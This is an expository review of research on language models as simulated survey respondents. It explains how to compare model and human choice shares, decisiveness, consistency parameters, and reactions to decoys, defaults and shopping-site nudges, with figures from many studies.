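# Why language models can be more decisive than humans in choice tasks, and what a large human–model gap says about simulation bias

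## What is compared when a language model stands in for human respondents?

A large language model is a program that continues a text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Since the early 2020s, researchers in psychology, economics, marketing and political science have given these models the questionnaires and experiments they normally give to people, and compared the models' answers with people's. A model instructed to answer as a participant is called a *simulated respondent*.

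Researchers substitute language models for human respondents mostly for practical reasons. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of how researchers validate such simulations, list the usual ones. Simulated answers are cheap and nearly instant, they might stand in for elites, small minorities and other groups that are hard to recruit, and they avoid the fatigue that long questionnaires cause in people. Some researchers want only a pilot, to catch a confusing instruction or choose among several designs before they pay anyone to take part. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran simulated versions of five economic experiments in minutes, at trivial cost. It is harder to establish whether the answers can count as evidence about people, and what it takes to correct them.

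### The task and the simulated respondent

Many of these studies use a *forced-choice task*, in which the respondent must pick one of a fixed set of options that does not include "don't know". Usually the researcher is interested in one option in particular, called the *target option*. The proportion of responses that select it is its *choice share*. For example, if a web shop puts a "bestseller" badge on one of two coffee makers to see whether the badge helps sell it, the coffee maker with the badge is the target. The target is not necessarily the better option, and choosing it does not make a response correct.

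Some designs measure several effects that can be compared. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles, such as two candidates for office, that differ on several attributes at once, and the analyst estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the chance that a respondent picks a profile. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, reran six published studies of this kind with five models. Each simulated respondent received the demographic details of one real participant and faced the same profiles, so differences in who answered or what they saw could not explain differences in the answers.

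A *persona prompt* describes the person the model has to answer as. Horton and colleagues used a single line, such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian", before asking whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used much more detailed prompts. They described each of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey through 31 attributes: country, nine facts about the person's life, and 21 ratings of personal values. One of their personas is a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who copes on her present income and finds it very important to make her own decisions. The model then gets a question, such as how worried she is about climate change, with five possible answers and an instruction to select exactly one and return nothing else. Each question is a separate request,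 or *call*, with no memory of earlier answers.

A "digital twin", a simulation of one specific person, is based on even longer material. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans some 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and preferences, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. The twin's prompt draws on those answers, but the researchers hold back the person's responses to a set of experiments and use them to test the twin.

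Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, follow a language model's answer up to the first word that settles which option it names. At that point the model has a score for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one word. The rule depends on the *temperature* setting: at 0 it always picks the most probable word, at 1 it draws a word according to the probabilities, and at higher values it first makes the probabilities more even.

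So the recorded choice may not reflect how much the model's probabilities changed. In Sun and Zhang's illustration, a model at temperature 0 chooses between two diaper brands, Pampers and Huggies, before and after Pampers cuts its price. The recorded choice switches to Pampers if the cut raises its probability from 0.49 to 0.51, but stays with Huggies if the cut raises it from 0.01 to 0.49, a far larger change.

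### An invented example

Suppose people and one language model both take part in an experiment with two conditions. In the control condition, they see two products. In the treatment condition, they see the same products, but one of them, the target, has a badge.

| Respondent type | Control | Treatment | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Model | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
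| Model minus humans | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |

*Respondent type* is the factor that records whether an answer came from a human or a model. Its *main effect* is the difference between the human and model choice shares, each averaged over the conditions. Humans choose the target 57.5% of the time on average and the model 87.5%, so the main effect is 30 percentage points. The *treatment effect*, the change in choice share that the badge causes, is 15 points for both humans and the model.

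An *interaction* is a difference in the size of one factor's effect across the levels of another. Subtracting one treatment effect from the other gives 15 − 15 = 0, so the table has no interaction in percentage points. The model chooses the target far more often than people do, but the badge changes both rates by the same 15 points.

Real data are rarely so tidy. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 read sentences about someone performing a task and rate that person's ability from 1 to 5. Some of the sentences contained the word "even" and others the word "only". Ratings were higher for "only" among both people and model, but the difference was 2.20 scale points for people and 3.58 for the model. That is an interaction: same direction, different size. (These are ratings rather than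 forced choices between products, but the subtraction works the same way.)

Because percentages stop at 100, a model already at 95% can gain only five more points. Statisticians therefore often analyse choices in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of choosing the target. For a choice share of 80%, the odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. An even split has log-odds of zero, and shares below 50% have negative log-odds. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up effects on this scale. Equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in log-odds, so the absence of an interaction in the table holds only for percentage points.

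### Decisive, or just fond of the target?

The invented model is more decisive than the humans, but the 30-point main effect alone does not establish that.

*Decisiveness* is how far choice probabilities lie from an even split, whichever option they favour. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, who study choices between pairs of gambles, measure it by taking the larger of p and 1−p for each version of the task and averaging:

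decisiveness = mean of max{p, 1−p}

The result ranges from 0.5, when every choice is a coin flip, to 1, when the answer is always the same. In the invented table, the humans score (0.50 + 0.65)/2 = 0.575 and the model scores (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875.

A *baseline shift* is a higher or lower rate of choosing the target in every condition. Strictly, it is an amount added to the log-odds in each condition. Unlike decisiveness, it has a direction, and two more invented cases show that equal decisiveness can go with very different rates of choosing the target. In the first, a second model picks the target 20% of the time in the control condition and 5% in the treatment condition. Its decisiveness is again 0.875, but its average rate is 45 points below the humans' average. In the second, which uses a different task, humans choose the target 35% of the time and a model chooses it 65% of the time.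 The gap is 30 points, as large as in the table, but both score 0.65 on decisiveness because they favor opposite options equally strongly.

The control condition of the original table gives a further clue. Greater decisiveness alone would raise a share of 65% and lower a share of 35%, but it would leave an even split unchanged because there is no preference to exaggerate. Humans in the control condition chose the target 50% of the time. If that 50% is treated as the choice probability of a single typical respondent, something besides decisiveness must favour the target for the model to reach 80%. A study in which the target is always the option people already prefer gives no such clue, because a taste for the target and greater decisiveness would both raise its share.

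### One respondent many times, or many respondents once

The 65% in the human row has a second ambiguity. Each person in the treatment condition might have a 65% chance of choosing the target, and would sometimes answer differently if asked again. Or 65% of people might be certain to choose it and the other 35% certain not to. A survey that asks each person once produces the same number either way.

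*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that pooled economic choice data can be badly misleading, because differences in taste between people can look like inconsistency within one person. In an experiment on snacks, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. A single person whose consistency depended only on how much better one snack is than another would not produce this pattern, since they should choose KitKat more often against fruit snacks than against M&M's. But a population in which everyone always chooses consistently could produce exactly these percentages. This would happen if 58% of people ranked KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last, 3% ranked KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's last, and 39% ranked fruit snacks first, with 23% preferring KitKat to M&M's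 and 16% preferring M&M's to KitKat.

Economists interpret choice frequencies in two ways, which Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, calls the individual interpretation, where one decision maker's preference varies, and the population interpretation, where preferences differ between people. Both use the same mathematics, so choice frequencies alone cannot show which is true. Even under one interpretation, different mixtures of preferences can generally produce identical frequencies. Exceptions exist for restricted kinds of choice, such as choices between lotteries when everyone obeys expected utility theory.

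The obvious remedy is to ask the same people twice. If each person has a 65% chance of choosing the target and answers independently each time, their two answers will match 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), compared with 100% if each person's choice is certain.

People's choices are neither random nor perfectly consistent. Toubia and colleagues repeated 17 tasks in a final wave of questions, which opened two weeks after the previous one, and found an average test–retest accuracy of 81.72%. This measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, so it is not exactly the share of identical answers. In a harder test, in *Experience and rationality under risk*, experimenters repeated a choice between options that the subject found almost equally good. Subjects made the same choice 70.8% of the time, and reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research. A human choice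 share therefore reflects both differences between people and some inconsistency within each person.

Sun and Zhang prove that when a model is called repeatedly with the same prompt, and sampling follows its probabilities unaltered, the share of calls that select an option converges on the model's own average probability for that option at the moment of choice. If 80% of a thousand calls select the option, they estimate that probability to within about 2.5 points for that model, prompt and temperature. The calls don't directly measure how a mixed population of consumers divides or how strongly a typical consumer prefers one brand. The model could have learned either from its training text, and Sun and Zhang leave open what the 80% represents.

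In practice, repeated calls often return nearly the same answer. Horton and colleagues asked their snow-shovel question 100 times for each combination of political view and price, at temperature 1, and in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical. Brousse and Radpour ran each of their prompts 20 times at the same temperature, for a total of 4,800 responses, and the model returned a 5 every time for sentences with "only". They conclude that runs vary because of noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people vary because they interpret the sentences differently.

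Suchecki and Florès measured the shortfall by having GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between repeated calls was about 12% of the variation among real people that the persona leaves unexplained. For example, two calls with the same Polish woman's persona will usually agree about climate change, though two real Polish women who share its 31 attributes may well disagree. The comparison is inexact because some of the human variation is surely measurement noise rather than lasting disagreement, but noise would have to make up most of that variation to close the gap.

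Calling a model 500 times with one prompt is closer to asking one respondent 500 times than to asking 500 people once each. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how people and models interpret conditional sentences, counts each model as one participant in its statistical analysis. This at least compares variation between models with variation between people, though it requires many models.

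Ge and colleagues estimate each model's probabilities from ten calls per version of a task and compare them with the choices of 360 people, whom they treat as a single population. The decisiveness formula therefore measures how repeatable a model's answers are, whereas for the humans it measures how far they agree with one another. A crowd in which 65% always choose one gamble and 35% always choose the other scores 0.65, although each person would individually score 1.

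The small number of calls also distorts the comparison slightly. Ten flips of a fair coin seldom split five to five, so a model with no preference would score about 0.62 on average, while 360 people who each flipped a coin would score about 0.52. Ge and colleagues report that their results changed little qualitatively when they went from ten calls to fifty, so this distortion is unlikely to explain much. Making more calls would not reduce the difference between repeatability and agreement.

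## Do language models choose more decisively than people?

Language models choose more decisively than people in most direct comparisons, but the size of the gap varies widely, and on some questions people are more decisive.

### Choices between gambles

Ge and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave the same gambles, all derived from three base pairs, to 360 people and 20 models: seven commercial models, seven whose parameters anyone can download, and six intermediate versions from the training of the open Olmo 3 family.

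| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair had one version with gains and one with losses. In the *explicit* versions, respondents read the odds and the amounts, as in the table. In the *history* versions, they saw only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked the models for an answer alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a brief mathematical reason. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

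The commercial models all scored higher than the human pool on decisiveness, measured as the mean of max{p, 1−p}. They fell into two groups with distinct patterns of choice. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally the most decisive. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were less decisive.

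The reasoning models behaved much like a calculator that always picks the higher average payoff. Their choice rates correlated with the calculator's at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. In the first pair, the average payoffs differ by only about 1%, but the calculator still picks A every time. People have little reason to agree on a near tie, so gambles like this one probably show the gap at its widest. Ge and colleagues suspect that their choice of pairs accentuated how far people depart from maximising the average payoff.

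The decisiveness score can also be high when a model has no preference between the gambles. The formula treats each ordering of the options as a separate question, so a model that always picked whichever gamble came first would score a perfect 1. This is a concern for the conversational models, whose choices depended strongly on the order. Order hardly affected the choices of the reasoning models or of people.

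### How closely choices follow value

To get past a raw lean towards one answer, the researchers fitted an equation that links choices to the values of the gambles:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the values of the two gambles to the respondent, after allowing for attitudes to risk and misjudged probabilities. The *scale*, β, multiplies the difference in value before it is converted into a choice probability. When β is zero, the respondent chooses at random, and when it is very large, the respondent almost always chooses the better gamble, even if it is only slightly better. Other researchers call this kind of parameter "choice consistency" or "inverse temperature". If A is better by 0.01 in fitted value, a scale of 27 gives a 57% chance of choosing A, a scale of 96 gives 72%, and a scale of 832 gives more than 99.9%.

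| Respondent | Gains, explicit | Losses, explicit | Gains, history | Losses, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1000 | 802 | 460 | 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 1000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Humans | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |

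For explicit gains, six of the seven commercial models have a higher scale than the human pool, and Gemini Flash has a lower one. For explicit losses, the human scale is practically zero. This could mean that people ignored value when choosing between losses, but the fit treats all 360 people as one respondent, so firm preferences in opposite directions would also bring the scale close to zero.

Several of these estimates are also imprecise. The researchers restricted every parameter to between 0.01 and 1000, so GPT-5.1's 1000 and the human 0.01 are the limits of that range. The 95% interval for the human scale runs from 7 to 379 for explicit gains and from 0.01 to 189 for explicit losses. For gains, the interval includes the estimates for all four conversational models but none of the three reasoning models.

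The models' intervals are odd in a different way. DeepSeek-R1's runs from 832 to 832, and Gemini Pro's runs from 951 to 951 although its estimate is 815. These widths are very unlikely to reflect precision, because once a model makes the same choice nearly every time, any large scale fits the data about equally well.

A second difficulty is that different equations can fit the same choices. The fits use prospect theory, a psychological theory whose standard version has a separate parameter for loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. When both gambles involve only losses, choices depend on the product of loss aversion and scale, so the two cannot be estimated separately. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred an equation with one scale for gains and another for losses, which produced the estimates in the table. When they also fitted the standard version, the human scale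 for explicit gambles dropped to 0.49 and the risk parameter moved from near neutrality to extreme risk aversion. The two versions fit the human choices about equally well, so these data do not show how much of the difference between people and models is noise and how much is a different attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues advise readers to trust the broad qualitative pattern more than any particular estimate.

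That pattern holds for the reasoning models when respondents see payoff histories. Their scales stayed at 100 or more, while the human scale was 7 for both gains and losses, with intervals that end below 12. The conversational models fell to roughly human levels, except that GPT-4.1 fell well below them for gains. Oddly, the human pool's raw decisiveness rose with histories while its fitted scale for gains fell from 96 to 7, so the two measures do not always move together.

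Three pairs of closely related open models make the role of reasoning clearer. The scale for explicit gains was 57 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1000 for its mathematical counterpart, 56 for the conversational version of Qwen3-30B and 726 for the "thinking" version, and 215 and 1000 for the same two versions of Olmo-3-7B. The scale for explicit losses was also higher for the second model in each pair. The result was less uniform with histories, where the mathematical Qwen2.5 reached only 7 for gains and had a lower scale for losses than the Instruct model. Olmo's developers started the conversational version from an early version of the thinking one, so that pair doesn't compare a model before and after reasoning training. Whatever in the training produces the difference, the pairs show that models of the same family and size can differ greatly in how firmly they choose.

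### Many choices from each person

In some psychological tasks, each participant makes dozens of choices, so researchers can estimate a scale for each person and avoid the problem of pooling.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used three such tasks. They recruited 120 people for each task, mostly students in Xi'an, and ran each of five models 120 times. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw from four decks of cards for 80 rounds and must learn which two pay better in the long run. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, they see ten boxes, some red and some blue, guess which colour hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they match items to cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice.

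The table gives the average choice consistency. The columns come from different equations, so only the comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Respondent | Iowa | Cambridge (size of bet) | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 15.9 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 7.2 | 0.51 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 48.7 | 0.55 |
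| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.52 | 125.4 | 0.44 |

Li and colleagues report that all five models were more consistent than people in the Iowa task. This overstates the result for Gemini, whose average equals the human one. The difference is significant only in a rank-based test, because a minority of very consistent people pull the human average above the human median of 0.35. In the Wisconsin task, four models were more consistent than people, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not differ significantly from people.

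The models differ much more from one another on the Cambridge task. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were far more consistent than people in the size of their bets, and the other three were clearly less consistent. Yet all five models guessed the more common colour almost every time, while people often failed to, particularly when the boxes split six to four. So within the same round, GPT-4o was more decisive than people about the colour and apparently less decisive about the bet.

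People bet little when the odds were poor and much more when they were good, while GPT-4o bet a moderate share of its points whatever the odds. The equation measures whether bets follow the values it calculates. Because it assumes that bets respond to the odds, it may count GPT-4o's rigid betting as noise.

For the colours, the equation errs in the opposite direction. Its parameter for how strongly guesses favour the more common colour cannot exceed 5, so with six red boxes, four blue ones and no bias towards either colour, the equation cannot put the chance of a red guess above 88%. The models' estimates are between 4.3 and 5, compared with 2.9 for people, and probably understate how decisive the models were.

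Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, compared successive OpenAI models with 747 people. Each person made 90 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and each model completed the task 30 times. Choice consistency rose with each version, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more consistent. None of the four is a reasoning model, so a model can be more consistent than people without reasoning training.

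In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 took the gamble about as often as people did, but its individual choices followed the values of the options much more strictly. Comparing only the overall rate of gambling would have missed this difference in decisiveness.

Newer models also tend to make the same choice in similar situations, with some variation between developers. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone, triage patients and allocate investments. In each task, the model first rated the danger of the situation and then chose one of five responses. Among trials with similar ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common response 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time overall and 66% of the time in the triage task. The paper reports no comparable figure for its 100 human participants, so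 these percentages measure repeatability but do not by themselves establish a gap between models and people.

### One-sided people and evenly split models

People can be as one-sided as language models when the incentives are strong enough. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game in which one player gains by matching the opponent's move and the opponent gains by avoiding a match. In game theory, the first player should choose Top and Bottom with equal probability, however large the prize for matching on Top, because a player who favours Top is easy to exploit. When that prize was eight times the basic amount, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies after reasoning. The game comes from a laboratory experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% of people chose Top.

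The opposite illusion appeared when the prizes gave no reason to favour either move. Gemma 4 chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and three commercial models did the same in 348 to 355 of 360. Because Foster had listed each move first equally often, each move's overall share was close to 50%. These models had no preference for Top or Bottom. They would look undecided on a measure that pools the orderings, but almost perfectly decisive on one that scores each ordering separately, as Ge and colleagues do.

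Foster could also switch reasoning on and off in three of the models without changing anything else. In one task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. People given such odds tend to choose each option about as often as the odds suggest. When the two probabilities were unequal, the model Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately, but only 46 times in 3,840 replies when it reasoned first. Gemma 4 could not become more decisive because it already chose the more likely letter in every immediate answer.

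### Choices between products and designs

Gambles and games have payoffs that a model can calculate. Most questions in market research do not, and there the evidence is more mixed.

Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, surveyed 461 American buyers of soft drinks for the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions. They built a twin of each person by giving GPT-4o that person's age, education, occupation and other demographic details. People and twins then selected which of eight brands they knew, would consider and would buy. Four of the brands were famous, such as Coca-Cola, and four were obscure, such as Moxie. Like the people, the twins selected famous brands more often than obscure ones, and each twin's selections matched its person's about 79% of the time on average. But the twins selected the famous brands more often than people did, and their answers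 varied significantly less.

Those two errors are partly the same. The variance of a yes-or-no choice is p(1−p), where p is the share of people who choose yes, and it shrinks as p moves away from one half. If, for example, 75% of people and 95% of twins chose Coca-Cola, the difference in shares alone would lower the variance from about 0.19 to 0.05.

Because people already favoured the famous brands, the inflation could also come from the twins' general tendency to favour brands. Their ratings show signs of this. On a seven-point scale, the twins gave the brands they had selected higher ratings than people did, whether the brands were famous or obscure. When GPT-4o answered in its own words and the text was then converted into a rating, the ratings varied more, though still less than people's.

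*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found both near-unanimous and well-spread answers within a single experiment. It compared ten models with unpublished responses from a 2010 South Korean survey about buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. Four models answered yes under every promotion when asked whether they would buy any noodles. People answered yes about 95% of the time, so these models differed little from people on this question.

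Models had much more room to be more decisive than people when choosing which of three brands to buy, but most did not settle on a single brand. Assigning everyone to people's favourite brand under each promotion would miss the real brand shares by 24.2 percentage points on average, the smallest error possible for any rule that picks one brand per promotion. Eight of the ten models had smaller errors, the lowest averaging 5.5 points, so they must have chosen more than one brand under at least some promotions.

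Conjoint experiments can make a model look less decisive than it is. Hung and colleagues found that simulated respondents often chose profiles with a given attribute at about the same rate as people did, but did poorly at reproducing whole profiles or individuals' choices. Each attribute appears in many profiles, some attractive and some not, so a respondent who always makes the same choice between two particular profiles can still produce a moderate share for each attribute.

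The clearest evidence against a general gap comes from Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*. They collected 29 real tests in which companies and other organisations had asked people to choose between designs, such as app screens, layouts or notifications. The tests contained 78 choice tasks and had 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 saw the same images and answered as a simulated audience. The researchers measured how evenly the choices were spread with normalised entropy:

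H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where k is the number of options and pᵢ is the share of option i. The result is 0 if everyone picks the same design and 1 if all designs are equally popular. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93 and people averaged 0.86. In a task with two designs, those values correspond to splits of about 65 to 35 and 72 to 28. So the model's choices were *more* evenly spread, and people had the clearer favourites. The most popular design was the same for both in only 53% of the tasks.

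However, Kuric and colleagues had described the whole audience in the prompt and had GPT-4.1 write the answers of 20 participants at once. A model that generates answers together can vary them to resemble a plausible crowd. When the researchers instead held a separate conversation for each simulated person, with that person's own details in the prompt, the entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.28, which for two designs is a split of about 95 to 5. The simulated participants agreed far more than real people did, and the distribution of choices differed significantly from the human one in 91% of the tasks, up from 44%.

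Changing the procedure altered the entropy of the answers, whereas two other changes did not. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left the entropy of the batched answers at 0.94, and switching to the newer reasoning model GPT-5.2 made no significant difference. The researchers did not report results for GPT-5.2 answering as separate individuals, so we cannot tell from their data whether reasoning widens the human–model gap for designs as it does for gambles.

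### Which models and which tasks?

The evidence that language models choose more decisively than people is strongest for reasoning models on problems where a respondent can work out which option pays more. Even there, the gap is not universal, since DeepSeek-R1 showed only ordinary consistency in card sorting. Among conversational models, the gap depends on the version and the task. GPT-4o is more decisive than people in repeated gambles, but GPT-3.5 is not, and several models are only as decisive as people, or less so, when they have to judge gambles from past payoffs. For products and designs, the design tests suggest that the gap appears when each simulated respondent answers alone and can reverse when one reply has to represent many people.

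In the repeated gambles, researchers compared models with individual people and found that some models choose more consistently. The studies of soft drinks, noodles and app screens compare a simulated crowd with a real one, so too much agreement among the simulated answers may mean only that they all came from the same model. In experiments with a nudge or a decoy, either greater consistency or the use of one model for every answer could explain an excess of choices for the target.

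## How strongly do models react to a nudge, a decoy or a purchase cue?

Some models react to nudges much more strongly than people do, others barely react, and some choose the target nearly every time without any cue. A control condition without the cue shows whether a model chose the target because of the cue or would have chosen it anyway, as in the invented badge example. Researchers also need people to do the same task to judge whether a model reacts more strongly than humans, and two of the largest recent studies had no human participants who did so.

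A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or changing the incentives much. Typical examples are a preselected product and a "bestseller" badge.

### Decoys

The *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, occurs when adding an option that is plainly worse than one existing option (the target), but not plainly worse than its rival, increases the target's share of choices. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 55 would be worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality, but better than the $130 phone on quality. It works as a decoy if adding it leads more people to choose the $350 phone.

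Itzhak and colleagues measured the effect as the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it, so a model that favored the target equally in both cases would score zero. The decoy effect predicts positive scores, but the four models trained to follow instructions scored between −0.18 and +0.24, and only three of their eight scores were positive. Flan-T5 scored +0.20 when the target was the cheaper product and −0.18 when it was the more expensive one. Adding either decoy may simply have made Flan-T5 choose the expensive product less often.

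Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a more regular effect. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one task, the first nurse, the target, had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care. The second nurse had the reverse, and the decoy had two and five, slightly less than the target in both. Across six occupations, adding the decoy raised the target's share of choices in every case except GPT-4 hiring a mechanical engineer. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. The two main candidates were meant to be equally good, but the target's share without a decoy was not always close to 50%, so its share with the decoy would, on its own, have been a poor measure of how strongly the models reacted.

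Later tests give conflicting results on whether models show the decoy effect. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found it in several GPT models, along with three other effects of adding an option, though the patterns differed somewhat from human ones. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the opposite for a model called Jev, which assigned texts to categories. Adding a category that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer and moved the log-odds towards the right one by about 0.10, whereas a decoy effect would have strengthened the wrong answer. However, sorting texts that have a correct label is quite different from choosing between products with different advantages.

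Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave people and models the same decoy test. They invited 501 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel to choose between printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. Each person's digital twin then made the same choices. The researchers wrote new product descriptions, so the model could not have seen them in training. Each respondent chose once between two options, once with a decoy added, and once with a third option meant to make one of the original two look like a compromise.

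The decoy raised people's log-odds of choosing the target by 0.36, enough to move a person from a 50% chance of choosing it to about 59%. (The published coefficient is 0.18, half this difference, because the analysis codes the two conditions as −1 and 1.) The twins' log-odds fell by 0.48, but the change was not statistically significant.

The twins still chose the target far more often than people did. The main effect of respondent type was 2.84 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing the target to about 94%. Since the decoy did not make the twins more likely to choose the target, they must already have favoured it when there were only two options. The compromise test had a similar result. People showed no effect, the twins moved significantly away from the target, and the main effect of respondent type was 2.90.

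Peng and colleagues also tested defaults, on 600 people and their twins, and this time the twins did react. In one task, respondents were told either that they were organ donors unless they opted out, or that they were not donors unless they opted in. The default had no detectable effect on people, 61% of whom were donors in the opt-out version and 59% overall. Among the twins, 88% were donors in the opt-out version and 71% overall. If the two groups were of equal size, about 54% of the twins and 57% of the people were donors in the opt-in version, so the twins' higher overall rate came entirely from their reaction to the default.

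People reacted significantly when the default was a green energy supplier, but the same twins did not. Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ donation experiment is well represented in the model's training data. They kept that experiment's original wording but changed the company names in the energy task.

### Defaults and suggestions in a game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had run with people. Players see a table of baskets and prizes. They know how many points each kind of prize is worth, but the number of prizes in each basket is hidden. They usually give up two points to reveal one of these numbers. Players reveal as much as they like and then choose a basket.

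In one version, the game first offers the basket with the most prizes as a default. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%, a rise of 66 points compared with 37 for people. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini started near the human rate and rose to nearly 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro finished at about 90%, which was not statistically different from the human rate.

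The default was usually worth taking because it spared the player the cost of searching. When a default was offered, average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points for people and from 163 to 180 for GPT-4o. Accepting it every time was therefore not a sign of poor judgement, but it did not match people's behaviour well.

The gap was larger when the game recommended a random basket before the player had chosen and revealed that basket's largest number of prizes for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the first choice, people switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often than that, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time.

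In another version, it cost less to reveal the numbers for one kind of prize. People looked at those numbers first 81% of the time. Three models did so more often, and most of the others less often. But people were better than every model at ignoring the cheaper numbers when they were of little use.

Cherep and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither removed the models' excess sensitivity to nudges. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their searches little. Putting 12 games played by real people into the prompt helped more. In the version with suggestions, the amount of information GPT-4o revealed was then no longer statistically distinguishable from the human pattern.

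### Badges in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) moved from a game to a simulated shopping website in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Seventeen models compared 50 pairs of similar products and put one of each pair in the basket. In two thirds of the trials, one product had an extra line of text, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same set of trials.

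The table shows how much each feature changes a product's choice share, in percentage points, for people and four of the models. For the last column, the researchers made the two products' ratings and prices equal. They did not run that version with people.

| Respondent | Higher rating | Viewed first | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.9 | – |
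| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 7.7 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

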